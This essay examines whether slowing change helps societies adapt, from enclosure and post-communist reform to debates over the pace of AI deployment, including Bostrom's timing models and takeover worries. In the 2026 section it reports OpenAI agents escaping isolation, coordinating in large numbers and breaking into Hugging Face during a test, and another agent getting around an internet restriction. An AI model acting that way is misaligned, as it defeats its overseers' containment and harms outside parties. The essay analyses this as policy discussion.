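Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the rate of a change is often no less important than its direction, and that a society which can't choose the direction may still be able to choose the rate. His main example was the enclosure of common fields in England, which turned farmland into sheep pasture and drove many villagers off the land. Polanyi accepted that enclosure improved the economy, but he credited the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs with slowing it enough for displaced people to find other ways to live.

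Suppose 1,000 weavers in a town will lose their jobs to machines, and the town can offer new work to 100 of them a year. If all the jobs disappear at once, the weavers spend a combined 5,500 years out of work. If 200 jobs go each year, the total is 3,500 years, and if 100 go each year, it is 1,000. Slowing the losses below 100 a year doesn't shorten anyone's wait any further, and it delays the cheaper cloth. The adjustment argument therefore only supports making change slow enough for people to keep up, whereas the averaging argument supports ever longer gaps between steps as long as preferences stay still.

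The example assumes that the pace doesn't affect the number of new jobs, but it may, since cheaper cloth leaves customers with more money to spend on other things. Historians also disagree about how many people the early enclosures displaced, so it's hard to say how much good the kings did.

Polanyi saw the same problem in the nineteenth century. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* notes that he acknowledged an "almost miraculous improvement" in production, but thought it came with terrible damage to ordinary people's lives. CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025) connects his remarks on speed to his account of the political reaction, in which workers, farmers, small businesses and even large capitalists ask the state to protect them from the market, often in alliances that cross ideological lines. If faster change drives more people to do this, a reformer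 who moves too quickly may provoke enough resistance to lose the reform.

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) is about how rapid change affects people's minds and bodies. He compared people living through it to travellers with culture shock who can't go home, because the place they came from no longer exists. He relied partly on research by Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who scored life events by how much adjustment they required. The death of a spouse scored 100 points and marriage 50. American sailors who had been through more change before a voyage tended to fall ill more often during it.

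People who marry usually want to, so if Toffler was right, a change can make people ill even when it satisfies a settled preference. But the link in the sailors' records was weak, and it concerned changes in individual lives. A new technology that spreads through a whole society doesn't necessarily disrupt each person's life in that way. People have since got used to computers, mobile phones and the internet without the general breakdown that Toffler feared, although he might have said that adjusting caused them stress.

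### Rate-induced tipping

Research on climate explains more precisely how speed alone can cause a failure. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish three ways a system can leave a stable state. Conditions may pass a point where the stable state ceases to exist, random disturbances may push the system out of it, or the stable state may move too fast for the system to follow, even though that state exists the whole time. They call the third mechanism *rate-induced tipping*.

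A duckling is following its mother across a pond. It swims at half a metre per second for every metre it is behind, but if it falls 3 metres behind, it loses sight of her and gives up. When she swims at 1 metre per second, the gap levels off at 2 metres and they both get across. If she crosses the same pond at 2 metres per second, the gap would have to reach 4 metres before the duckling matched her speed, so it loses her after she has swum about 5.5 metres.

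The gap levels off, as it did when preferences lagged behind a changing world. If a system closes a fraction k of the gap per unit of time and fails when the gap reaches R, the highest safe speed is kR, which is 1.5 metres per second for the duckling.

A slightly faster change can be enough to stop a system from recovering. In a simple model of the Earth's temperature, Ashwin and colleagues gradually change how strongly the planet reflects sunlight at different temperatures. A stable temperature exists throughout, and the starting and finishing conditions are the same in every run. At a rate of 0.18 per year, the temperature departs from the stable value and then returns, but at 0.19 it never returns. There may also be little warning. Some researchers look for patterns in a system's fluctuations that signal its stable state is about to disappear, but Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to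 assume that those patterns would appear before rate-induced tipping.

Applying this to a society is an argument by analogy. The paper mentions the social sciences only as a possible area of application, and nobody has measured how fast a country's courts, schools and employers catch up with change, or how far behind they can fall before they stop working. People can also prepare for a change they see coming, or spend money on catching up faster, which the duckling can't. But the analogy suggests that harm may not grow in proportion to speed, so a country that coped well with one pace of change might cope much worse with a slightly faster one.

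### The countries that left communism

The end of communism in Europe came closer than most events to a test of fast against slow reform. The debate was partly about whether reforms should be reversible. According to Roland, supporters of the "Washington Consensus" advised governments to use a brief period of popular support to push everything through and make it irreversible. Members of the school he favors, which he traces partly to Popper, thought the results of reform were too uncertain for that. They wanted governments to experiment, keep what worked and reverse what didn't.

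Irreversibility has an advantage, since the people who lose from a good reform will use any opportunity to undo it. But it also made Russia's bad privatisation very hard to correct. By the end of 1994, the government had privatised a large part of the economy, mostly by handing out vouchers and selling firms cheaply to insiders. It wanted to prevent a return to communism, but according to Roland, the few people who gained most became powerful enough to block tax reform and stronger enforcement of the law.

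China freed its prices gradually. Firms still had to deliver a fixed quota at official prices, but could sell anything beyond the quota at market prices. People who benefited from the old prices kept most of their advantage while a market grew alongside the plan. Output rose strongly for two decades, and early successes in farming helped build support for harder reforms in state industry.

However, Poland freed most prices almost overnight in January 1990, and its economy shrank and then recovered. Roland accepts that central Europe's experience broadly supports the Washington Consensus on political strategy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes much further, finding that rapid reformers had shorter recessions than gradual ones and did far better on income and on the United Nations Human Development Index, which also counts education and life expectancy.

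These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefits of speed, because countries didn't choose their speed at random. Central European governments had strong public support and could hope to join the European Union, which made the hardship easier to accept and a return to the old system less likely. Both advantages were weaker in Russia. China was a poor, largely agricultural dictatorship, so its success may be weak evidence of what would have worked in Poland.

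It's also difficult to say which countries were fast. Grigoriadis describes Poland's shock therapy of 1990 but adds that Poland delayed mass privatisation for years and carried it out on a smaller scale than planned. Poland therefore freed prices quickly but privatised slowly, while Russia did both quickly. Estonia reformed very fast and Slovenia cautiously, yet both were in the first group of applicants to the European Union. East Germany, where people's preferences took so long to change, got its new institutions fastest of all, but West Germany paid for them.

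### Privatisation and deaths

The most serious evidence for the adjustment argument concerns deaths. *Mortality in Transition*, the protocol for a study of Russia, Belarus and Hungary, cites an estimate of 7 million excess premature deaths in post-communist countries in the first half of the 1990s. Alcohol and stress were the main immediate causes, but researchers disagree about the underlying causes.

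In a 2009 paper in *The Lancet*, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed the speed of privatisation for higher death rates among working-age men in post-communist countries between 1989 and 2002. They defined mass privatisation as moving at least a quarter of large state firms into private hands within two years through vouchers and giveaways. It was associated with a rise of about 13% in male mortality, and they suggested that unemployment was part of the reason. They found no significant rise in countries where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organisation such as a church or trade union. This would fit the adjustment argument well, since people with more support could presumably cope with faster change.

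Critics including John Earle and Scott Gehlbach dispute the result. They found that it didn't hold up when they recalculated which countries had mass privatisation, allowed time for the policy to affect health, or took account of trends already under way in each country. They also found no sign that Russian regions with more privatisation had higher mortality in the early 1990s. Stuckler and his coauthors defended their findings.

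Existing trends matter because male mortality in the Soviet Union fell sharply in the mid-1980s, during Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, and was rising again before the decade ended. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* gives Russian rates of 1,113 deaths per 100,000 in 1990 and 1,875 in 1994, a rise of 68%, compared with 63% in Latvia. Some of the men who died in those years might have died earlier without the campaign. The end of the Soviet Union also brought a deep economic crisis, and some of its effects would have been severe no matter how slowly the government sold state factories.

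Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems. In *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017) compared Russian towns that depended on a single industry and found higher mortality among working-age men where privatisation had been fast. Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because towns with failing factories may have privatised differently from the rest. It seems plausible that rapid privatisation caused deaths in some places, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

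### Sweden changes sides

Some changes are most dangerous when they are half finished. Ashwin and colleagues outline a case in which a system has time to tip during a slow change but gets safely past the danger during a fast one. Sweden faced a much simpler version of this problem when it switched from driving on the left to the right.

If one driver in ten had switched to the right first, 18% of meetings between two drivers would have involved one keeping left and one keeping right. With half the drivers switched, it would have been 50%. These mismatches would have continued until the gradual switch was complete. People would also have learned nothing useful from the first step, because driving on the right is safe only when everybody does it.

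Such changes have what economists call *strategic complementarities*, meaning that the best choice for one person depends on what others do. Girardi, Veneziani and Wengle (2023) note in *Great expectations* that many researchers also see them in the move from central planning to markets. Opening an honest business is profitable if courts and suppliers are honest, but perhaps not otherwise. This was part of the case for reforming everything at once. Unlike traffic, though, an economy can function when it is only half reformed, as China's did for years.

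Sweden switched to driving on the right on Sunday 3 September 1967. The authorities had kept most traffic off the roads overnight. At 4:50 a.m. the remaining vehicles stopped, moved carefully to the other side and waited until 5:00 before driving on. The following Monday had 125 reported road accidents, none of them fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Drivers were probably being unusually careful at first, since accident rates returned to their old level within about two years.

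In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters opposed the change. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963, and no serious movement to reverse it followed. Had the government relied on consultation before every step, it would never have started. The switch on the road was sudden, but the government had spent four years changing signs, junctions and buses and teaching people what to do, so they had plenty of time to adjust beforehand.

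Swedes also had good evidence that driving on the right would work, since their neighbors already did it and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. They didn't need a first step to find out. A society considering a sudden transformation by AI has no neighbors who have already lived through one.

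## The arguments for rapid deployment

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has argued that companies should release AI early and often, so that people get to know weak systems before strong ones arrive. If that's right, rapid deployment makes the transition more gradual. Other supporters of rapid deployment don't claim this. They argue that people are dying of conditions a powerful AI could cure, so being cautious also leads to deaths.

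### Early release as a kind of gradual change

OpenAI's best-known case for rapid deployment is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023. The company didn't think society could or should stop AGI forever, so it looked for the safest way to get there. It proposed to release increasingly powerful systems and learn from each one, so that society wouldn't have to get a single huge change right on the first try. This would give governments time to write rules and the economy time to adjust. People could also "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low", which is very close to the idea that people discover their settled preferences by living with small changes.

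OpenAI restated this view in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company now saw AGI as the result of steady improvement and wanted to learn about safety from systems in use, not from theoretical scenarios. The Decoder adds that this position suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. The argument may still be right, but a company that earns money from its releases isn't the best judge of when to hold one back.

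The argument for rapid deployment rests on four claims: frequent releases keep the steps small, people learn something useful from each release before the next one comes, developers can correct a release that goes badly, and holding systems back makes the eventual change more sudden.

### Small steps at a fast pace

Frequent releases make each step smaller without slowing the overall pace. Forty quarterly releases are clearly better for learning than one release after ten years, since people can object after the first one. But public moods can last for years, so a dozen releases could easily arrive during the same craze or panic.

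The steps may also stop being small when they matter most. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AI that can speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that starts slowly would probably be fast in its final stages.

In a hypothetical example, AI capability doubles once a year until AI starts to improve itself. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes six months, the second takes three, and ten take just under a year. A company with quarterly releases would double capability over its first two releases and double it again with the third. The fourth release would include the remaining eight doublings, making it 256 times as capable as the third. To limit each release to one doubling, the company would have to publish the tenth about nine hours after the ninth, which is too soon for people to learn what they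 want.

AI research hasn't reached that point, though it has moved in that direction. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours.

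Scott Alexander sympathetically summarizes OpenAI's argument in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. People can prepare better for problems such as unemployment or misinformation when they have concrete AI systems to think about. This seems right for problems that weak systems already cause, but less convincing, even if releases come at a comfortable pace, for problems that appear only when AI can do nearly everyone's job.

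People also use products they disapprove of. A translator may think AI translation is ruining the profession and still use it every day because competitors do. The company that sells it will see a loyal customer, but the same person might have voted against AI translation if the country had held a vote beforehand. Usage figures therefore can't replace the consultations that the proposal for small steps relies on. OpenAI did say in 2023 that major decisions about AGI should involve public consultation.

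### Taking a release back

A company can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. OpenAI listed open-sourcing among the ways to promote the use of AI.

Most releases fall somewhere between easily reversible and irreversible, because people build things around them. Suppose a school district introduces an AI tutor and doesn't replace the human tutors who leave. In the first year, the district could easily drop the AI. After five years, it would have to find and train a whole new staff. The company that provides the AI could still switch it off, but hardly anyone would want it to.

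A release also shows competitors what is possible, and they keep that knowledge even if the developer withdraws the product. If they respond by spending more on AI, early release shortens the time before the next advance. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that deployment could speed up an unsafe race. It said it would significantly change its plans if the drawbacks came to outweigh the benefits, but didn't say how anyone would know when that had happened.

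### Whether delay builds an overhang

OpenAI's other reason for speed was to limit overhang, the spare computing power that could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In 2023 many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then develop slowly, partly because there would be less overhang if it came soon.

Suppose the computing power available for training AI doubles every year, and governments freeze the size of AI systems for five years, then lift the limit all at once. Developers could then train systems with 32 times as much computing power as before. Without the freeze, they would have reached the same size in five doublings, and people could have reacted to each one.

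The size of the jump depends on chip factories expanding as fast during the freeze as they would have without it. But developers who can't train larger systems have less reason to buy chips. If computing power grew by only 20% a year, the jump after five years would be about 2.5-fold.

Governments could also lift the limit in stages. If they let AI systems grow fourfold each year while the available computing power doubled, developers would need five years to use up the 32-fold backlog. Progress would be faster than normal, but there would be no single jump. Governments would still have to be able to enforce a limit after years of pressure to drop it. Lifting the limit in stages also works less well for better algorithms, which researchers might develop on small computers and then apply all at once.

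Early release can also create the spare computing capacity it is supposed to use up, because successful products attract money that companies spend on chips. Overhang is therefore a good reason to plan how a pause will end and to be wary of pauses that cover training but not hardware, but it is a weaker reason to avoid pausing at all.

### What happened in 2026

AI companies released models faster than most of the economy could adopt them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August. Slow adoption gives society some protection from rapid releases, but it also means that most firms learn nothing from one release before the next arrives. Unused capability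 then builds up even though AI companies aren't holding it back, and firms could later adopt it suddenly.

The most serious incident of the summer happened in July, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the attack ended on 13 July and the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack didn't come from a public release, so slower deployment wouldn't have prevented it, and neither would years of experience with public products.

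OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a new model planned for October. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

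Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" and wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where necessary, but that broader measures were also needed. Two other OpenAI publications leave room for a slowdown. *AI progress and recommendations* suggests that safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to AI that can improve itself. *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and society can keep up.

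A two-week pause may be long enough to repair a faulty test environment, but it is far too short for the public to learn anything about what it wants. The pauses of 2026 served to correct mistakes, and the case for them would have been the same if everyone's preferences had been perfectly stable.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that waiting is itself dangerous, whereas the arguments above treat it as safe, if sometimes counterproductive. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette, because the patient may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation.

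His calculations take what philosophers call a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose these people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence might keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

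(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold is that high largely because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people want to choose between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let p be the risk of an immediate launch and r the rate at which that risk falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, which is 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400. The waiting time that gives people the most expected years of life is

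(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths of people whom a successful launch would have saved. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of risk. In that year 2.5% of people die, and a launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, which also comes to 2 points. The two are almost equal, so it's best to wait only about eight months.

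| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and the research finishes quickly if it is very fast.

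Bostrom then adds other assumptions. The next table shows two of his cases, both with an initial risk of 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years |
| People care 3% less about each later year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
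| Extra years matter less in a longer life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes don't overturn the overall pattern of modest delays. That is fair for the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column the optimal launch date moves from now to 29 years away and back again, depending on assumptions that reasonable people could easily disagree about. Even a launch at the optimal time would be very dangerous by ordinary standards. After the 8.4-year wait in the last row, the chance of catastrophe would still be 21%.

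### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

These models let developers launch at any time. In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between its completion and its full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow after a year or so, once they have solved the easier problems.

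In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the following year. The best pause is under four months if an immediate launch would have had a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if the risk would have been 50%.

In Bostrom's model, the people in charge should also speed up development if they can. In the 20% case, the best option is to have AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by four years. His figures imply a risk at launch of about 10% instead of 8%. The earlier launch is still better in the model because nearly a tenth of the population would die during the four extra years of waiting.

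Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully. This is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI recommended in 2023. OpenAI wanted the public to get experience with each system along the way, while Bostrom thinks a pause is most valuable once a finished system is ready for release. Society could follow both pieces of advice, but only if developers who had released every earlier system early could still delay the last one.

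The metaphor also assumes that the harbor is safe. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, which is supposed to be what makes the pause worthwhile. Bostrom does allow for the world becoming more dangerous once AGI is close, and in his models this danger shortens the best pause. In one scenario with a 20% initial risk, doubling everyone's death rate during the pause cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to less than seven months. But if much of the danger came from the untested system, it might be better to approach the harbor more slowly.

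Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy, partly because pauses could go wrong in many ways in practice. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful countries or to the military. Enforcing a pause may require a powerful apparatus of control. A very long pause may last until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, which nobody could then control.

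He finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which a company ahead of its competitors uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new authority, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, so these pauses would be short.

A temporary pause may also become permanent without anyone choosing that. The people deciding may be fairly young and healthy and prefer to wait another twenty years. By then, a new group of fairly young and healthy people may be in charge and prefer to wait for the same reason. If this keeps happening, the launch never takes place, even though each postponement looks sensible.

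### What the patients want

The best time to launch advanced AI depends partly on how long a person has left to live. Under Bostrom's basic formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. A vote on the pace of AI could therefore divide people by age and health even if they agreed on all the facts.

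Bostrom mentions that people also care about their relatives, but thinks this may roughly cancel out, since the old love their grandchildren and the young love their grandparents. Olle Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds this far too narrow in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that the analysis mostly measures people's well-being and ignores what they want. He suspects that an average person offered a thousand years of life at a substantial risk of human extinction would think the question was mad rather than name an acceptable percentage. He believes nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

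Early release doesn't provide this consent, because hundreds of millions of people might happily use each new chatbot without agreeing to the last step.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He writes that people want the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world better than they do now.

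People's preferences about long life may be unsettled. Many say that seventy or eighty years is enough. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. So people who haven't reached old age may misjudge how much they will want to go on living. The patients might also have adapted to poor health, but that would only give them less reason to trade time for better health, without making them want to live any less. Either way, a young majority that voted to wait might be voting against its own later wishes.

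Other critics think Bostrom leaves out some possible outcomes. A small group might gain control of superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. His formula also gives the same result for a 95% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 95% of people, because the expected years of life are the same. With the figures above, it would favor killing 95% of humanity so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Most people would regard that as mass murder, even if they would consider a gamble in which everyone faced the same odds.

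If medicine greatly reduced deaths from ageing without AGI, Bostrom's argument would support a much longer delay, because fewer people would die during the wait. A 90% fall in the risk from ageing could make it reasonable to wait 50 years. Someone who accepts his reasoning but fears superintelligence therefore has good reason to fund research on ageing.

### If future generations count

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objects to the person-affecting view. He argues that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. He thinks this view largely determines Bostrom's answer, and that the article should have made this much clearer. Bostrom replies that he doesn't consider the view the whole truth, and that philosophers often work out the implications of one view at a time. He adds that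 governments spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future. That is true, but a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to whether any exist.

To see how much depends on this, suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that a successful launch makes it secure. Individual deaths during the wait, however terrible, then don't count in the calculation. The risk in waiting is that something other than AI, such as an engineered plague, destroys humanity first. We can use the same formula, with the yearly chance of this in place of m₀ and m₁ set to zero. The chances in this table are invented.

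| Initial risk and yearly fall | Bostrom's basic model | Other extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Other extinction risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 29 years | 8 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 38 years | 17 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | Launch at once | 170 years | 3 months |

Counting future generations can change the best time to launch superintelligence from immediately to 170 years from now. But the delay almost disappears if the world is dangerous enough without superintelligence. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could be right when future generations are counted, if the delays made extinction less likely.

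None of these models includes a benefit from spending time working out what people want. In all of them, a successful launch leads to a good life, and the only question is whether people survive to enjoy it. Someone who thinks a society could survive and still lock in a bad future would have another reason to wait, one that wouldn't shrink as the technical risk fell.

### Slowing down in order to decide

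William MacAskill, the philosopher who promoted the long reflection with Toby Ord, expects AI to speed up technology much more than human judgment. If a century of progress took place in ten years, an event like the Cuban Missile Crisis would last a little over a day instead of thirteen. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the discussions during the crisis, thought a quicker decision would probably have been more aggressive.

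The same applies to ordinary politics. Suppose a parliament needs four years to agree on a law about AI and employment. If technology moved ten times as fast, the law would come into force after what used to be forty years of change. Slowing an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would narrow the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of lawmaking. AI advisers would also help by speeding up parliaments, but members would still have to read the advice and trust it.

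Lock-in makes the mismatch worse. Past rulers who wanted to fix their values forever eventually died, and their followers reinterpreted what they had said. MacAskill points out that an AI system can keep exactly the same goals across many copies and correct any errors that arise. A hasty decision could therefore last far longer than any constitution has. One remedy he has considered is a legal framework for AI that expires after two decades, so that everyone has to start again. Such a law could be passed quickly without being made permanent.

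In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill accepts much of the case for Popper's piecemeal engineering, which proceeds by small steps, but thinks it fails when many enormous problems arrive together. Someone who always fixes the most urgent problem may pursue a quick cure or a rapid gain in wealth and damage humanity's long-term prospects. He argues that people need some idea of where they are going, even if they can't yet describe an ideal society. He compares them to lost travellers who climb to higher ground, or to a teenager who gets a good education before choosing a career.

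MacAskill suggests that viatopia should keep many futures open and have things that are useful whatever people eventually want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Rapid AI progress would bring wealth and knowledge sooner, but keeping the risk of catastrophe low probably requires patience. MacAskill criticizes piecemeal engineering because it doesn't help us decide whether to speed AI up or slow it down, but viatopia doesn't either until someone decides how much of one good to give up for another.

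### Whether slow development only postpones disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that slower development would help. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they are predicting where AI development leads, not the route it takes. Dangerous AI might be six months away or more than a decade away. Either way, they argue, AI would keep improving, people couldn't improve themselves fast enough to keep up, and machines would gain more and more power. Once some group of AI systems could take the planet's resources, the future would go badly unless some part of that group cared deeply about free and happy people.

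They therefore want governments to ban the development of advanced AI worldwide. Bostrom adds that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

Bostrom's basic model can capture part of his disagreement with his critics. If the risk of a launch is 99% and safety research never reduces it, the best choice under the model is never to launch, even though it counts only living people. At 95%, the best choice is to launch at once. But his critics mainly object to his assumption that risk falls steadily over time. Waiting ten years removes about 65% of the risk if it falls by 10% a year, but none if researchers learn nothing useful in that time, however gradually AI spreads through society.

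OpenAI answers that researchers learn most from working with capable systems, so gradual progress reduces the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that methods which control a weak system may fail on one that is smarter than its makers, and no amount of success with the weak system would show beforehand whether they will. The Hugging Face incident is also inconclusive. It revealed a serious weakness while people could still repair it, which fits OpenAI's argument, but it also showed that a leading developer had failed to contain systems much weaker than superintelligence.

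Even if a disaster is going to kill everyone, postponing it by ten years would be very valuable because eight billion people would live longer. People might also use that time to agree on the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, or they might get so used to AI that they no longer see a need for one.

### What each proposal would slow down

The proposals are easier to compare if we separate the growth of capability from deployment and from choices that nobody can undo.

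| Proposal | Capability | Deployment | Irreversible choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2023 | Fast, perhaps slower at critical moments | Early and frequent | Public consultation on major decisions |
| Bostrom | Fast until AGI exists | A short pause before full release | The launch waits for months or a few years |
| MacAskill | Slower if human judgment can't keep up | Depends on what keeps options open | As late as possible |
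| Yudkowsky and Soares | Banned worldwide | No release of advanced AI | Superintelligence waits for a very long time |
| Small steps to learn what people want | Any speed | Slow, with consultation between steps | Late, or never |

The last row shows that people who want time for their preferences to settle don't strictly need capability to grow slowly. The system in the Friday example can shorten the working week slowly because it is willing to hold back and has no rivals that are unwilling to do the same.

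Fast capability growth and slow deployment are hard to combine when several developers are competing. A company with a three-month lead can wait about three months before someone else releases a similar system. To wait for years, it would need an enforceable agreement with its competitors, and probably with their governments. It could also try to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up, as Crescendo does in the LessWrong timeline, but then people would lose their say in who runs the world.
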